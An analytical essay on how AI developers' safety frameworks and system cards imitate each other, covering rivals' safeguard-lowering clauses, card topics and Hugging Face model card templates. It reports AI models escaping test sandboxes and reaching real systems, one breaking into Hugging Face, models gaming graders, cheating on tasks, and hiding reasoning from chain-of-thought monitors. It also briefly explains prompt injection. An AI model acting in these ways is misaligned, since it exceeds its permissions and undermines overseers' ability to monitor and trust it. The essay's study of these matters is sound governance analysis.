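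Cohere, which mainly sells models to businesses, departed furthest from the originals. Its framework has four of the nine elements and covers risks that its own customers face: malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code. Cohere published the framework as it had promised at Seoul, but the pressure to publish evidently did not oblige it to copy the originals' contents.

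The law affected the contents more directly in OpenAI's case. The Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the EU. It covers cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that METR's template takes from the European code. The European list explains these contents much better than copying from Microsoft would, though Microsoft's 2025 framework has the same title. OpenAI says in the new document that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach, which may go beyond the law.

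### The race to the top

In a 2025 version of its safety policy, Anthropic wrote that it hoped the document would serve as "a prototype for other companies". When it released version 3.0 in February 2026, it explained why it wanted rivals to adopt similar policies, a strategy it called a "race to the top". A company that adopts expensive safeguards alone may fall behind its competitors, but if they adopt similar ones, none of them falls behind and the whole industry becomes safer. Voluntary policies might then become industry standards or the basis for laws.

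In the same post, Anthropic judged that part of the plan had worked. Other companies adopted frameworks, and some also built filters against bioweapon requests much like its own. Governments in California, New York and the EU began to require frameworks. Anthropic has an interest in this account of its influence, and the Seoul deadline explains the timing of the second wave at least as well. But it is plausible that Anthropic influenced the form of the documents, since no documents of that form existed before September 2023.

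Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching one of its thresholds would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer easily argue that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

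Nine of twelve companies already had thresholds in their frameworks when the first company to use them reported that thresholds were hard to apply. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of imitation under uncertainty. Anthropic has since stopped listing required controls for future levels of ability and instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

GovAI hoped that other developers would adopt the risk reports in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy but worried that they would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Meta's second framework strengthens some commitments and weakens others, though nothing in it links these changes to Anthropic's update. Meta added loss of control as a risk and promised "preparedness reports" with each major release, as well as a "model spec" describing how its models should behave. "Preparedness" and "model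 spec" are OpenAI's terms, and "scaling" in the framework's new title recalls the title of Anthropic's policy.

In the second version, Meta also removed the words "stop development and" from one of its own sentences. The first version had said that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development and implement the measures" in a table. The table still allows development to continue only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels, but Meta decides what is acceptable.

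### The clause on competitors

Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies say or imply in their frameworks that a rival's conduct can affect their own safeguards. The underlying idea is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI or one that already contains a competitor's poorly protected model.

Under its first policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it broadened the exception to cover any other developer that created a serious risk by passing, or being about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI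 added a section on marginal risk that April. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were less explicit, judging a model by what it adds to existing tools, which may include other companies' models.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a clause that lets them lower their safeguards in response to a rival's model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. OpenAI's clause has more conditions than Anthropic's. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed a model that would trigger the clause, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering them, and stay more protective than the rival. The two clauses share their reasoning and the promise of public acknowledgement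 but very little wording. One company may have adapted the other's clause, or both may have reacted to the same competition.

Such clauses could lower safeguards step by step. In an invented example, four companies each receive 1,000 requests a month for help with a weapon, and each blocks 99% of them, so 40 get through in total. Company A weakens its safeguards and blocks only 90%, which raises the total to 130. Company B then invokes its clause and lowers its rate to 92%, which is still more protective than A. This lets through another 70 requests and raises the total by 54%. Companies C and D then do the same in turn, each adding another 70 requests, which raises the total by 35% and then 26%.

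The total is now 340, more than eight times the starting total. Each company after A could say that it was adding proportionately less than the one before, because the earlier ones had raised the baseline. If A later drops to 80%, the rest can move to 82%. A rule that keeps everyone above the weakest company doesn't stop the weakest from falling. Williams and colleagues describe both a sudden "race to the bottom" after one company defects and a slow version in which small increases go unnoticed.

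The example assumes that people keep using the same company's model. Suppose instead that everyone who wants a weapon knows A has the weakest safeguards and goes there. A then lets through 400 of the 4,000 requests whatever the others do, and their stricter safeguards protect nobody. This is the best argument for the clause. Safeguards can also be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI made a form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% more computing. A company has reason to ask what it gains from such spending if people can easily use a rival's unprotected model.

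Williams and colleagues doubt that the necessary conditions hold. Criminals may not know which model is weakest, may find it hard to switch, or may get more help from two models together than from either alone. The argument is weaker still for other harms. The harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice grows with the number of people using it, even if a competitor's chatbot is just as bad. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second such model roughly doubles the risk.

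A company that wants to use the clause must also find out how capable and how well protected its rival's model is. Much of the public evidence is in the rival's own model cards and announcements, which may be incomplete. If a rival leaves a safeguard out of its card, perhaps to keep it secret from attackers, others could conclude that the safeguard does not exist and weaken their own. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it seems unlikely that a company could judge a rival's model with confidence.

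Developers can compare themselves with competitors without weakening their safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, which makes the baseline the best current practice rather than the worst. Developers can also fix the baseline in time. In its tests for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI already compares what a novice could do with the model against what the same person could do with the tools of 2021. A competitor's release cannot change that baseline, but it can still trigger the separate clause on safeguards.

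Google DeepMind and Meta have kept only parts of the clause. Google DeepMind removed its most explicit sentence in September 2025 but still said it might adjust security if publicly available models with similar abilities had weaker protection. Meta used to call a model critical only if a disaster would not occur without that model. Its main test is now whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one, compared with a world without general-purpose AI, so a rival's release is no longer much of an excuse. The older test remains in one part of Meta's definition of critical risk.

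OpenAI was still applying its Preparedness Framework in September 2026, when it rated a model called Astra as its first to reach the critical level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The clause was therefore presumably still in force, but it may not survive the rewrite of the framework that OpenAI had announced in August. The company was responding to Astra's abilities and to a break-in at Hugging Face by one of its own unreleased models, not to a competitor's policy.

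Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, adds that earlier versions of the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones.

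An appendix to the policy now also describes when Anthropic will work to match competitors' stronger safety measures. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case for its safety, it will reduce overall risk at least as much as they do, and delay its own models until it can. If a single competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

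## What published system cards share and what they leave out

As safety frameworks spread, the cards that accompany new models grew much longer. The main text of OpenAI's GPT-4 card, from March 2023, was nearly thirty pages long. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counts 122 pages in Anthropic's card for Claude 4, from May 2025, and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, has more than 200. Many of the added pages are about subjects that several developers now cover, such as cyberattacks and deceptive behaviour by the model. Even very long cards give at most a paragraph each to the electricity that training uses and the people who label the data.

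### Fourteen topics compared

The table shows how three system cards cover fourteen topics. The page counts for Claude Fable 5.1 are approximate and come from the contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The last column gives examples from other cards, including OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Google's two documents on Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta's card for Llama 4.

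| Topic | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 4 (May 2025) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Part of a section on weapons | Section | 16 pages | Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.20 |
| Cyberattacks | Section | Section | 14 pages | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.20 |
| Ability to do AI research | No section | Section | 9 pages | Gemini 3 Pro |
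| Deception and alignment | Part of a section on risky behaviour | 29 pages | 49 pages | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Awareness of being tested | No section | Part of the alignment assessment | 3 pages | GPT-6 Astra |
| Cheating on tasks | No section | Section | 1 page | GPT-6 Astra |
| Prompt injection | Jailbreaks only | Section | 9 pages | GPT-5.2, GPT-6 Astra |
| Readability of reasoning | No section | Part of the alignment assessment | 3 pages | GPT-6 Astra |
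| Model welfare | No section | Section | 27 pages | – |
| Outside testers | More than 50 experts | Apollo Research, Eleos AI Research and others | METR and others | GPT-6 Astra |
| Bias | Section | Section | 7 pages | GPT-5 |
| Training data | A few sentences | Short section | Under a page | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Environmental cost | No section | One paragraph | No section | Llama 4 |
| Data labour | A footnote | One paragraph | One paragraph | Some Google and Cohere reports |

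Most of the topics that had no section in the GPT-4 card are about the model's own conduct. Developers now have far more conduct to report, because models in 2026 write software and operate computers for hours with little supervision, while models in 2023 mostly answered questions in a chat window. The alignment chapter of the Fable 5.1 card, which includes the pages on test awareness, cheating and readable reasoning, is longer than the main text of the GPT-4 card.

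Outside testers appear in every card in the table, but they get little space. The Future of Life Institute counted two pages of external evaluations in the Claude 4 card, compared with 36 pages on the most severe risks and 29 on alignment. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says it ran most of the tests itself. That card has about two pages on outside testing of the model's ability to do AI research.

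Developers write very little about training data. Anthropic describes a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and says that its web crawler obeys instructions from site owners, but it gives no quantities. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, found no meaningful differences between this passage and earlier versions. OpenAI has become briefer. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, it listed publicly available information, data from business partners, and material from users and human trainers. In the Astra card a year later, it mentions only "diverse datasets", which it filtered partly to reduce personal information. Google DeepMind, by contrast, promised that its Gemini 3 Pro card would contain more about training data than its earlier cards did.

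Companies copy most often from their own previous cards. xAI called its August 2025 document the *Grok 4 Model Card* and its April 2026 document a system card, yet the second still contains the phrase "In this model card", which suggests that xAI reused its own earlier text. The two cards also open with nearly the same sentence. Both introduce xAI's latest model and credit it with "state-of-the-art performance across challenging academic and industry benchmarks", but xAI replaced "tool-use" with "multi-agent" in the list of abilities.

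Google sometimes refers readers to an earlier card instead of repeating it. For more on known limitations and acceptable uses, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card directs them to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is about three weeks older. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 16 Gemini cards published or updated between January and early November 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon in October, so referring to earlier cards saves work. But readers can easily miss a limitation of the new model if only the old card describes it.

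### Sections that spread

Harmful manipulation, the use of AI to distort what large numbers of people believe or do, became a common heading within about a year. OpenAI had discussed the subject earlier, as disinformation, in the GPT-4 card. In July 2025 the European code of practice listed harmful manipulation as one of four severe risks. Google DeepMind covered it in the version of its framework issued that September. xAI gave it a section in the Grok 4.20 card in April 2026, and OpenAI included it in its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. By September, Anthropic was comparing Claude Fable 5.1's test results with a "harmful manipulation threshold".

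All four companies had signed at least the safety chapter of the European code. The order of the dates and the identical name therefore fit coercive isomorphism, in which outside pressure makes organizations alike. Each company could have used the name without reading a rival's card. The shared heading doesn't show whether they copied one another's tests for manipulation.

Prompt injection spread through system cards for a more practical reason: models began to browse the web and open e-mail. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an e-mail, and an AI agent that reads it follows them as if they came from its user. A model that cannot browse or open e-mail has little exposure, which is one reason the GPT-4 card dealt only with jailbreaks, in which users try to trick a model into breaking its rules. OpenAI treated prompt injection as one of the main risks of Operator,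 a web-browsing agent, in the card it published in January 2025. Anthropic reported tests for it in its Claude 3.7 Sonnet card a month later. By December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included prompt injection as a routine heading between jailbreaks and vision.

A one-month gap is too short to conclude that Anthropic took the section from OpenAI. Anthropic had released its own computer-use tool in October 2024 and faced the same problem. This fits the contingency explanation, in which firms with the same task arrive at the same controls, better than it fits imitation.

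The tests now have a common source. For the Astra card, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks, and reported results from Gray Swan's arena for indirect prompt injection (IPI). Anthropic also reports a result on an external benchmark called Indirect Prompt Injection, and calls Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, its most robust model so far on that test. Shared testers can give readers a comparison between rival models, which they rarely get from a card.

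OpenAI's own figures are harder to compare over time because the content under the same heading has changed. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the share of indirect attacks that its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. But OpenAI has retired two prompt injection tests from earlier cards because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. It also warns that scores in older cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because the test questions, grading and company policies have changed.

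Whether models can tell they are being tested is a newer topic in system cards. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, which makes every other safety score in the card less informative. Anthropic covered the issue briefly in its Claude 4 card and at much greater length in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card in September 2025. A year later, both Anthropic and OpenAI were searching their models' written reasoning for remarks about graders.

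The two companies use different names for this. Anthropic's heading is "Verbalized grader awareness". OpenAI says a model is "metagaming" when it reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI uses "oversight gaming" only when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test.

Anthropic published its card on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published its own on 3 September. On 9 September, OpenAI renamed its section "Verbalized Metagaming and Oversight Gaming" to stress that it measures only what a model puts into words. Researchers had been writing about "verbalized" awareness for at least a year, so both companies could have taken the word from that literature, rather than OpenAI taking it from Anthropic.

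The evidence of a shared professional norm is better for readable reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, urged developers to measure how well such monitoring works and to publish the results in system cards. Both September 2026 cards include unfavourable results. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which it considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

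Neither company had an obvious commercial reason to publish these findings. Competition and imitation are less plausible explanations than a norm that rival researchers, including some of the two companies' own employees, had endorsed together.

### Model welfare

Anthropic has had much less success getting others to adopt its section on model welfare, which considers whether a model has experiences or interests that deserve moral concern. It introduced the section in the Claude 4 card in May 2025 and has kept it since. The Claude 4 card also included an assessment by Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the subject. Eleos contributed findings to the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview as well, which Anthropic later corrected to match the final version of the Eleos report.

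The welfare chapter of the Fable 5.1 card takes up about 27 pages, nearly four times as many as bias and election integrity together. Anthropic interviews the model about its circumstances, asks which tasks it prefers, and looks for expressions of distress during training and in use. It also makes the model choose between being helpful and getting something that might benefit it, such as being told about harmful mistakes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had a mildly positive view of its situation. The model's most frequent concern was that its answers might be worthless because Anthropic had trained it to give them.

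Other developers have shown little sign of copying the coverage of model welfare. xAI's outline of the Grok 4.20 card covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Google DeepMind's framework report on Gemini 3 Pro covers severe risks to people. OpenAI opens the Astra card with the seven most important things to know about the launch's safety, and none concerns the model's welfare.

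The welfare assessment lacks several things that helped other sections to spread. No law requires one, and it does not help a customer who wants to know whether a model will leak company files. Its main evidence is the model's self-reports, which Anthropic acknowledges are doubtful. A rival that copied the section would also have to explain why it sells a product that might be able to suffer. Anthropic's prominence has evidently not been enough to make rivals copy the section, although DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts that uncertain organisations will imitate a prominent one. Perhaps its rivals are not uncertain, and have decided that the question does not merit a 27-page section.

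### Cards after the 2026 test incidents

In the summer of 2026, models from several developers reached real computer systems during tests that should have kept them isolated. Until then, system cards typically reported how well a model performed in a cyberattack test but included little about what kept the attack inside the test. The cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in early September were among the first that could address these incidents.

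OpenAI included a section on how it uses Astra internally. After the incident involving its own models, the company put strict controls on training and testing, then tightened them when it realised that Astra might reach the critical level for cybersecurity. It encrypts saved copies of the model and limits who can use them. It monitors every run in which the model has access to tools, and the monitoring system alerts staff who can stop the work. New versions have to pass alignment tests before wider use inside the company, and OpenAI paused any work that did not meet the new rules. The section doesn't explain how OpenAI separates a test from the internet, so an outsider cannot judge whether the same failure could happen again. OpenAI may have security reasons for withholding the details.

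Six days after publication, OpenAI added an explanation of how one of its alignment tests related to the incident and to Astra's training. It also expanded its warning that a model that shows no failures in tests may still be unreliable in other settings.

Anthropic now rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests. The Fable 5.1 card also reports a new incident, in which a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident's severity as low. It kept the overall risk at "low" three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

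The Fable 5.1 card has no heading about how Anthropic isolates its tests. The company has instead added tests of what models try to do. The September card has a section on attempts at cyberattacks outside the assigned task. By Mowshowitz's account, the November card for Fable 5.2 has sections on sandbox escapes and on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public software registries. These tests are useful, but they treat the incidents as a problem with the model. Whether a test environment had a working barrier depends on the company, and a developer could report it in a few lines, such as whether the environment had internet access and who checked.

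### From test result to decision

A shared heading shows only that two companies wrote about the same subject. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay comparing eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, proposes a stricter standard, which is that a reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. If a card omits a step, it may still be candid and detailed, but the reader has to take the company's judgement on trust.

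Anthropic's test for harmful manipulation has such a missing step. The company had a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training run a simulated influence campaign. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic then classified the result as inconclusive because the test no longer distinguishes well between strong models and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but Anthropic could have raised them before it ran the test, and a threshold has little force if a company can discount the result that crosses it.

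Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the biological tests in the Fable 5.2 card. Anthropic's second threshold for chemical and biological risk, CB-2, applies to a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In one exercise, teams used the model on a difficult research problem, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In the scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

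Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but he objects that the company does not say which scores would have led to the opposite conclusion. He describes the general procedure as collecting a lot of data and then going by "vibes", though he thinks the decisions are mostly good. The problem will grow if each model scores a little higher than the last, because no single increase will look large enough to change the conclusion.

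### Social impacts in 186 release reports

The largest study of gaps in these documents, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), covers the kinds of harm that Mitchell and colleagues invented model cards to address. It examines 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Earlier work, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, had looked at developers' risk tests only in aggregate.

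The researchers scored each report on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report got 0 for a subject it did not address, 1 for a vague mention (such as a statement that the company checks for bias), 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail for a reader to interpret it. For environmental and financial cost, the researchers gave credit for information about hardware and resource use.

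Developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77, while those by third parties, mostly academic papers and public leaderboards, averaged 2.64. The developers' figure apparently includes material they published after release, because reports at release mostly averaged less. Companies and nonprofits each averaged 0.56 at release, governments 0.36 and academic developers 0.77.

The gap between developers and outsiders is real, but the method exaggerates it. Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, and a paper about bias will naturally describe its test of bias in detail. But they included developers' reports whether or not these discussed social impacts. The comparison shows where a reader can find detailed evidence, but it doesn't show that outsiders have tested most models. Outsiders concentrate on well-known models from the United States and, to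 a lesser extent, China.

Long cards did not earn high scores. Anthropic averaged 0.51, behind Google at 1.30, Meta at 1.18 and OpenAI at 0.74. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights, also beat Anthropic, with 0.77. Much of DeepSeek's score came from financial cost, where it averaged 1.4. Its report on the V3 model, for example, put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million, a type of figure that American companies rarely publish. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, formerly called Zhipu AI, averaged 0.29.

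These scores do not rank the developers on safety in general, because the seven subjects exclude biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception, which fill most of Anthropic's pages. Reuel and colleagues left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute for the same reason. They judged only whether the developer described a test, not whether the test was good.

The study's quarterly averages can be combined into yearly ones, weighted by the number of models:

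| Year | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Environmental reporting fell furthest. It was the best-covered of these four subjects in 2022, but its score has since dropped to less than a seventh of what it was. Coverage of bias also declined, though most of the decline had happened by 2024. In 2025 its score rose from 0.32 in the second quarter to 1.09 in the third, but the third-quarter sample had only eleven models, so it is too early to say whether the decline is continuing.

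Part of the change could come from the mix of developers, since the 2022 sample is small and a few unusually open projects could raise its average. Reuel and colleagues therefore also compared successive models from the same company, where a change in the sample cannot explain a decline. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for its most recent one. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines.

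Meta is the main exception on environmental impact, with an average of 2.75. In its Llama 4 card, Meta estimated that training had caused about 2,000 tons of greenhouse gas emissions, a kind of figure that much longer cards lack. Fortune reported that safety experts criticised the same card as inadequate on safety. The card was about as short and sparse as the one Google had just issued for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

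Other companies have mentioned environmental impact without giving figures, or have dropped the subject. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card had a heading called "Implementation and Sustainability", under which the company praised the efficiency of its chips but gave no figure for electricity or emissions. Anthropic's Claude 4 card had a paragraph on the company's carbon footprint, which said that outside experts analyse company-wide emissions every year but also gave no figure. The Fable 5.1 card has no heading on the subject.

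Data labour is the rarest subject, appearing in 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%). Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card has two sentences on crowd workers. The company says that it hires people through outside platforms to compare answers and test safety, and that it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe working conditions. The passage omits how many people do this work, where they live and what they earn.

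Anthropic had a similar passage in the Claude 4 card, yet Reuel and colleagues gave the company an average of 0.0 for labour. Their own rules give a vague mention a 1. They may have decided that a statement of principle is not an evaluation, or they may have missed the passage. A single annotator produced most of the scores, with spot checks and a second reading of 390 items, so small differences between companies don't mean much. The finding that companies report almost nothing on labour would hold however they scored this passage.

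### Why these subjects disappear

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked for commercial and nonprofit developers. The group was small, anonymous, and mostly from Europe and North America, so their answers cannot explain what any particular company did, but they suggest that the gaps have different causes.

Interviewees complained that good tests did not exist for most social impacts and that designing new ones took a great deal of time. One said that bias depends so much on context that there were no proper tests for it. The lack of good tests is a reasonable explanation for thin reporting on privacy and labour, but not on environmental impact, which developers reported in 2022 and then stopped reporting.

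One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies report nothing about it because they do not want to look bad. Another said of bias that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said that developers often run an evaluation only if it helps sell the product, affects a business measure or is legally required.

Developers covered sensitive content more consistently than any other subject. Interviewees explained that companies fear being embarrassed by a chatbot that produces hate speech. A toxic answer can end up in a screenshot with the company's name on it, but when a customer's software treats job applicants in a biased way, the problem is much harder to trace back to the developer.

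The interviews help to explain why companies copy some sections and not others. Pages on prompt injection reassure customers who are about to give an agent access to their e-mail, and pages on weapons or manipulation prepare a developer for questions from regulators. But a developer that is the only one to publish its emissions gives critics a figure to cite and gives its competitors an advantage. Companies that are unsure whether to include a subject also imitate omissions, because they can see that most respected rivals leave it out.

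Outsiders can fill in some of what system cards omit. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias by asking it thousands of questions, and academic researchers do this in more detail than the developers. But outsiders cannot use this method to find out how much electricity a training run used or what a data labeller earned. Even a willing developer may have trouble reporting emissions, because they depend on the local power supply, and one interviewee said that some of the companies that rent out computing power would not disclose the zip code of the data centre.

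## Templates and inherited text in downstream model cards

The cards compared so far describe models that their publishers trained themselves. Many developers instead start from a model someone else released. They may fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), quantize it (store its weights less precisely so it can run on a smaller computer), attach an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or merge it with another model. Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of these derivatives, and much of the text in their cards comes from Hugging Face's template and software rather than from the parent model's card.

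### How the template works

A model card on Hugging Face is a text file that the site displays on the model's page. It usually starts with metadata, a short record in a fixed format that lists details such as the licence, language and parent model. Below the metadata, developers can write what they like, and Hugging Face offers a template. Many of the template's headings follow the 2018 proposal by Mitchell and colleagues, and Mitchell later joined Hugging Face. The template also contains hidden notes on what belongs under each heading, and placeholder text for the developer to replace.

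The usual placeholder is "More Information Needed". In *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) explained why they chose this phrase for an earlier Hugging Face dataset template. They saw a card as a living document that anyone could add to, and hoped a visible gap would encourage the author or another user to fill it. They also knew that the person who uploads a dataset may not have made it and may lack the information needed. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model has the same problem, since the parent model's training data may be secret.

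Developers apparently leave many of these gaps unfilled. In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) counted the words in 1.58 million Hugging Face cards, leaving out common ones such as "the". The two most frequent words were "information" and "needed", followed by "model" and "optional", most likely because many developers never replaced the placeholder.

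"Mixed" and "precision" are also in the top twenty. Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest that developers prefer specific technical descriptions, but the template has a hidden note that lists "mixed precision" among the possible training settings, so many developers may never have typed the words. The counts need some caution, because Bajcsy and Keyrouz list "available" and "base" among the words that occur in none of the cards, which is hardly possible.

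Unless the developer changes the template's default warning, the card will state that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model", without naming any. A researcher who searches cards for words like "risks" could count this sentence as safety information.

Some software writes the card itself. When a developer fine-tunes a model with Hugging Face's standard training program, the program can produce a card that names the parent model and lists the training settings and test scores. These details are available from the training run, but the model's purpose and how it might cause harm are not, so the program puts a placeholder under those headings. It also adds a comment, hidden from ordinary visitors, with a request that the developer proofread and complete the card and then delete the comment.

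### Early studies of what developers filled in

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) reports that calling a file a model card did little to change its contents. Bhat and colleagues turned the 2018 proposal for model cards into 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a card explains when not to use the model, and applied them to 132 documents. Fifty came from Hugging Face, 28 from companies and 24 from projects on the software-sharing site GitHub that had chosen to write model cards. The other 30 were ordinary GitHub model descriptions that didn't mention model cards.

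The Hugging Face cards contained about as much of the proposed information as the ordinary descriptions. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. Companies and the GitHub developers who had adopted the format voluntarily did better, but across all 132 documents, only 32% covered unsuitable uses and fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem. Hugging Face labelled every description a model card and offered training materials, but did not check the content. Its staff had written at least four of the cards for the models' creators.

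Bhat and colleagues checked only whether information was present, so their scores overrate vague cards. They also did not follow most links to research papers. A third of the documents linked to a paper without summarising it, and some of the missing information may be in those papers.

A much larger study, Liang, Rajani and colleagues' *What's documented in AI?* (2024), covered all 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

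| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The section on environmental impact was the rarest. Of the 639 cards that had one, 542 contained standard text generated by AutoNLP or its successor AutoTrain, Hugging Face tools that train a model and estimate the carbon emissions. Excluding those cards lowers the share of cards with the section from 2.0% to 0.3%. A template can therefore spread a useful disclosure when the software can make the measurement, as with emissions, but no training program can work out by itself which people a model might harm.

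The share of cards with a training section was rising by 0.2% a week, and the environmental section was also becoming more common. All the other sections were becoming rarer. A growing share of cards written by software could explain this pattern, but Liang and colleagues tested that explanation only for the environmental section.

Developers had little evidence that a fuller card was worth the effort. In an experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Average weekly downloads rose by about 2% for the 26 models in the first batch, no more than for similar models without new cards, though Thanksgiving fell in the weeks after that batch and may have hidden an effect. For the 16 models in the second batch, they rose by 29%.

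### Shorter cards and more standard text

By 2025 cards were more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 67% of 1.86 million Hugging Face models had a card. The median card had 2,073 characters, or about 238 words. The shortest had 11 characters, and the longest had 18 million, probably because someone had uploaded something other than documentation.

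Laufer and colleagues grouped models into families, in which a model is the parent of the derivatives made directly from it. Nearly every model in a family had a card, but where parent and child both had one, the child's was about 5,000 characters shorter on average, or roughly half as long. If developers usually copied the parent's card and added a description of their changes, the child's card would be longer.

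A shorter card is sometimes just as good. Someone who fine-tunes a model to summarise legal documents does not need to repeat the full account of the parent's training, as long as readers can find the parent's card. But Laufer and colleagues also found more standard text in the shorter cards. About 30% of derivatives had cards with the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

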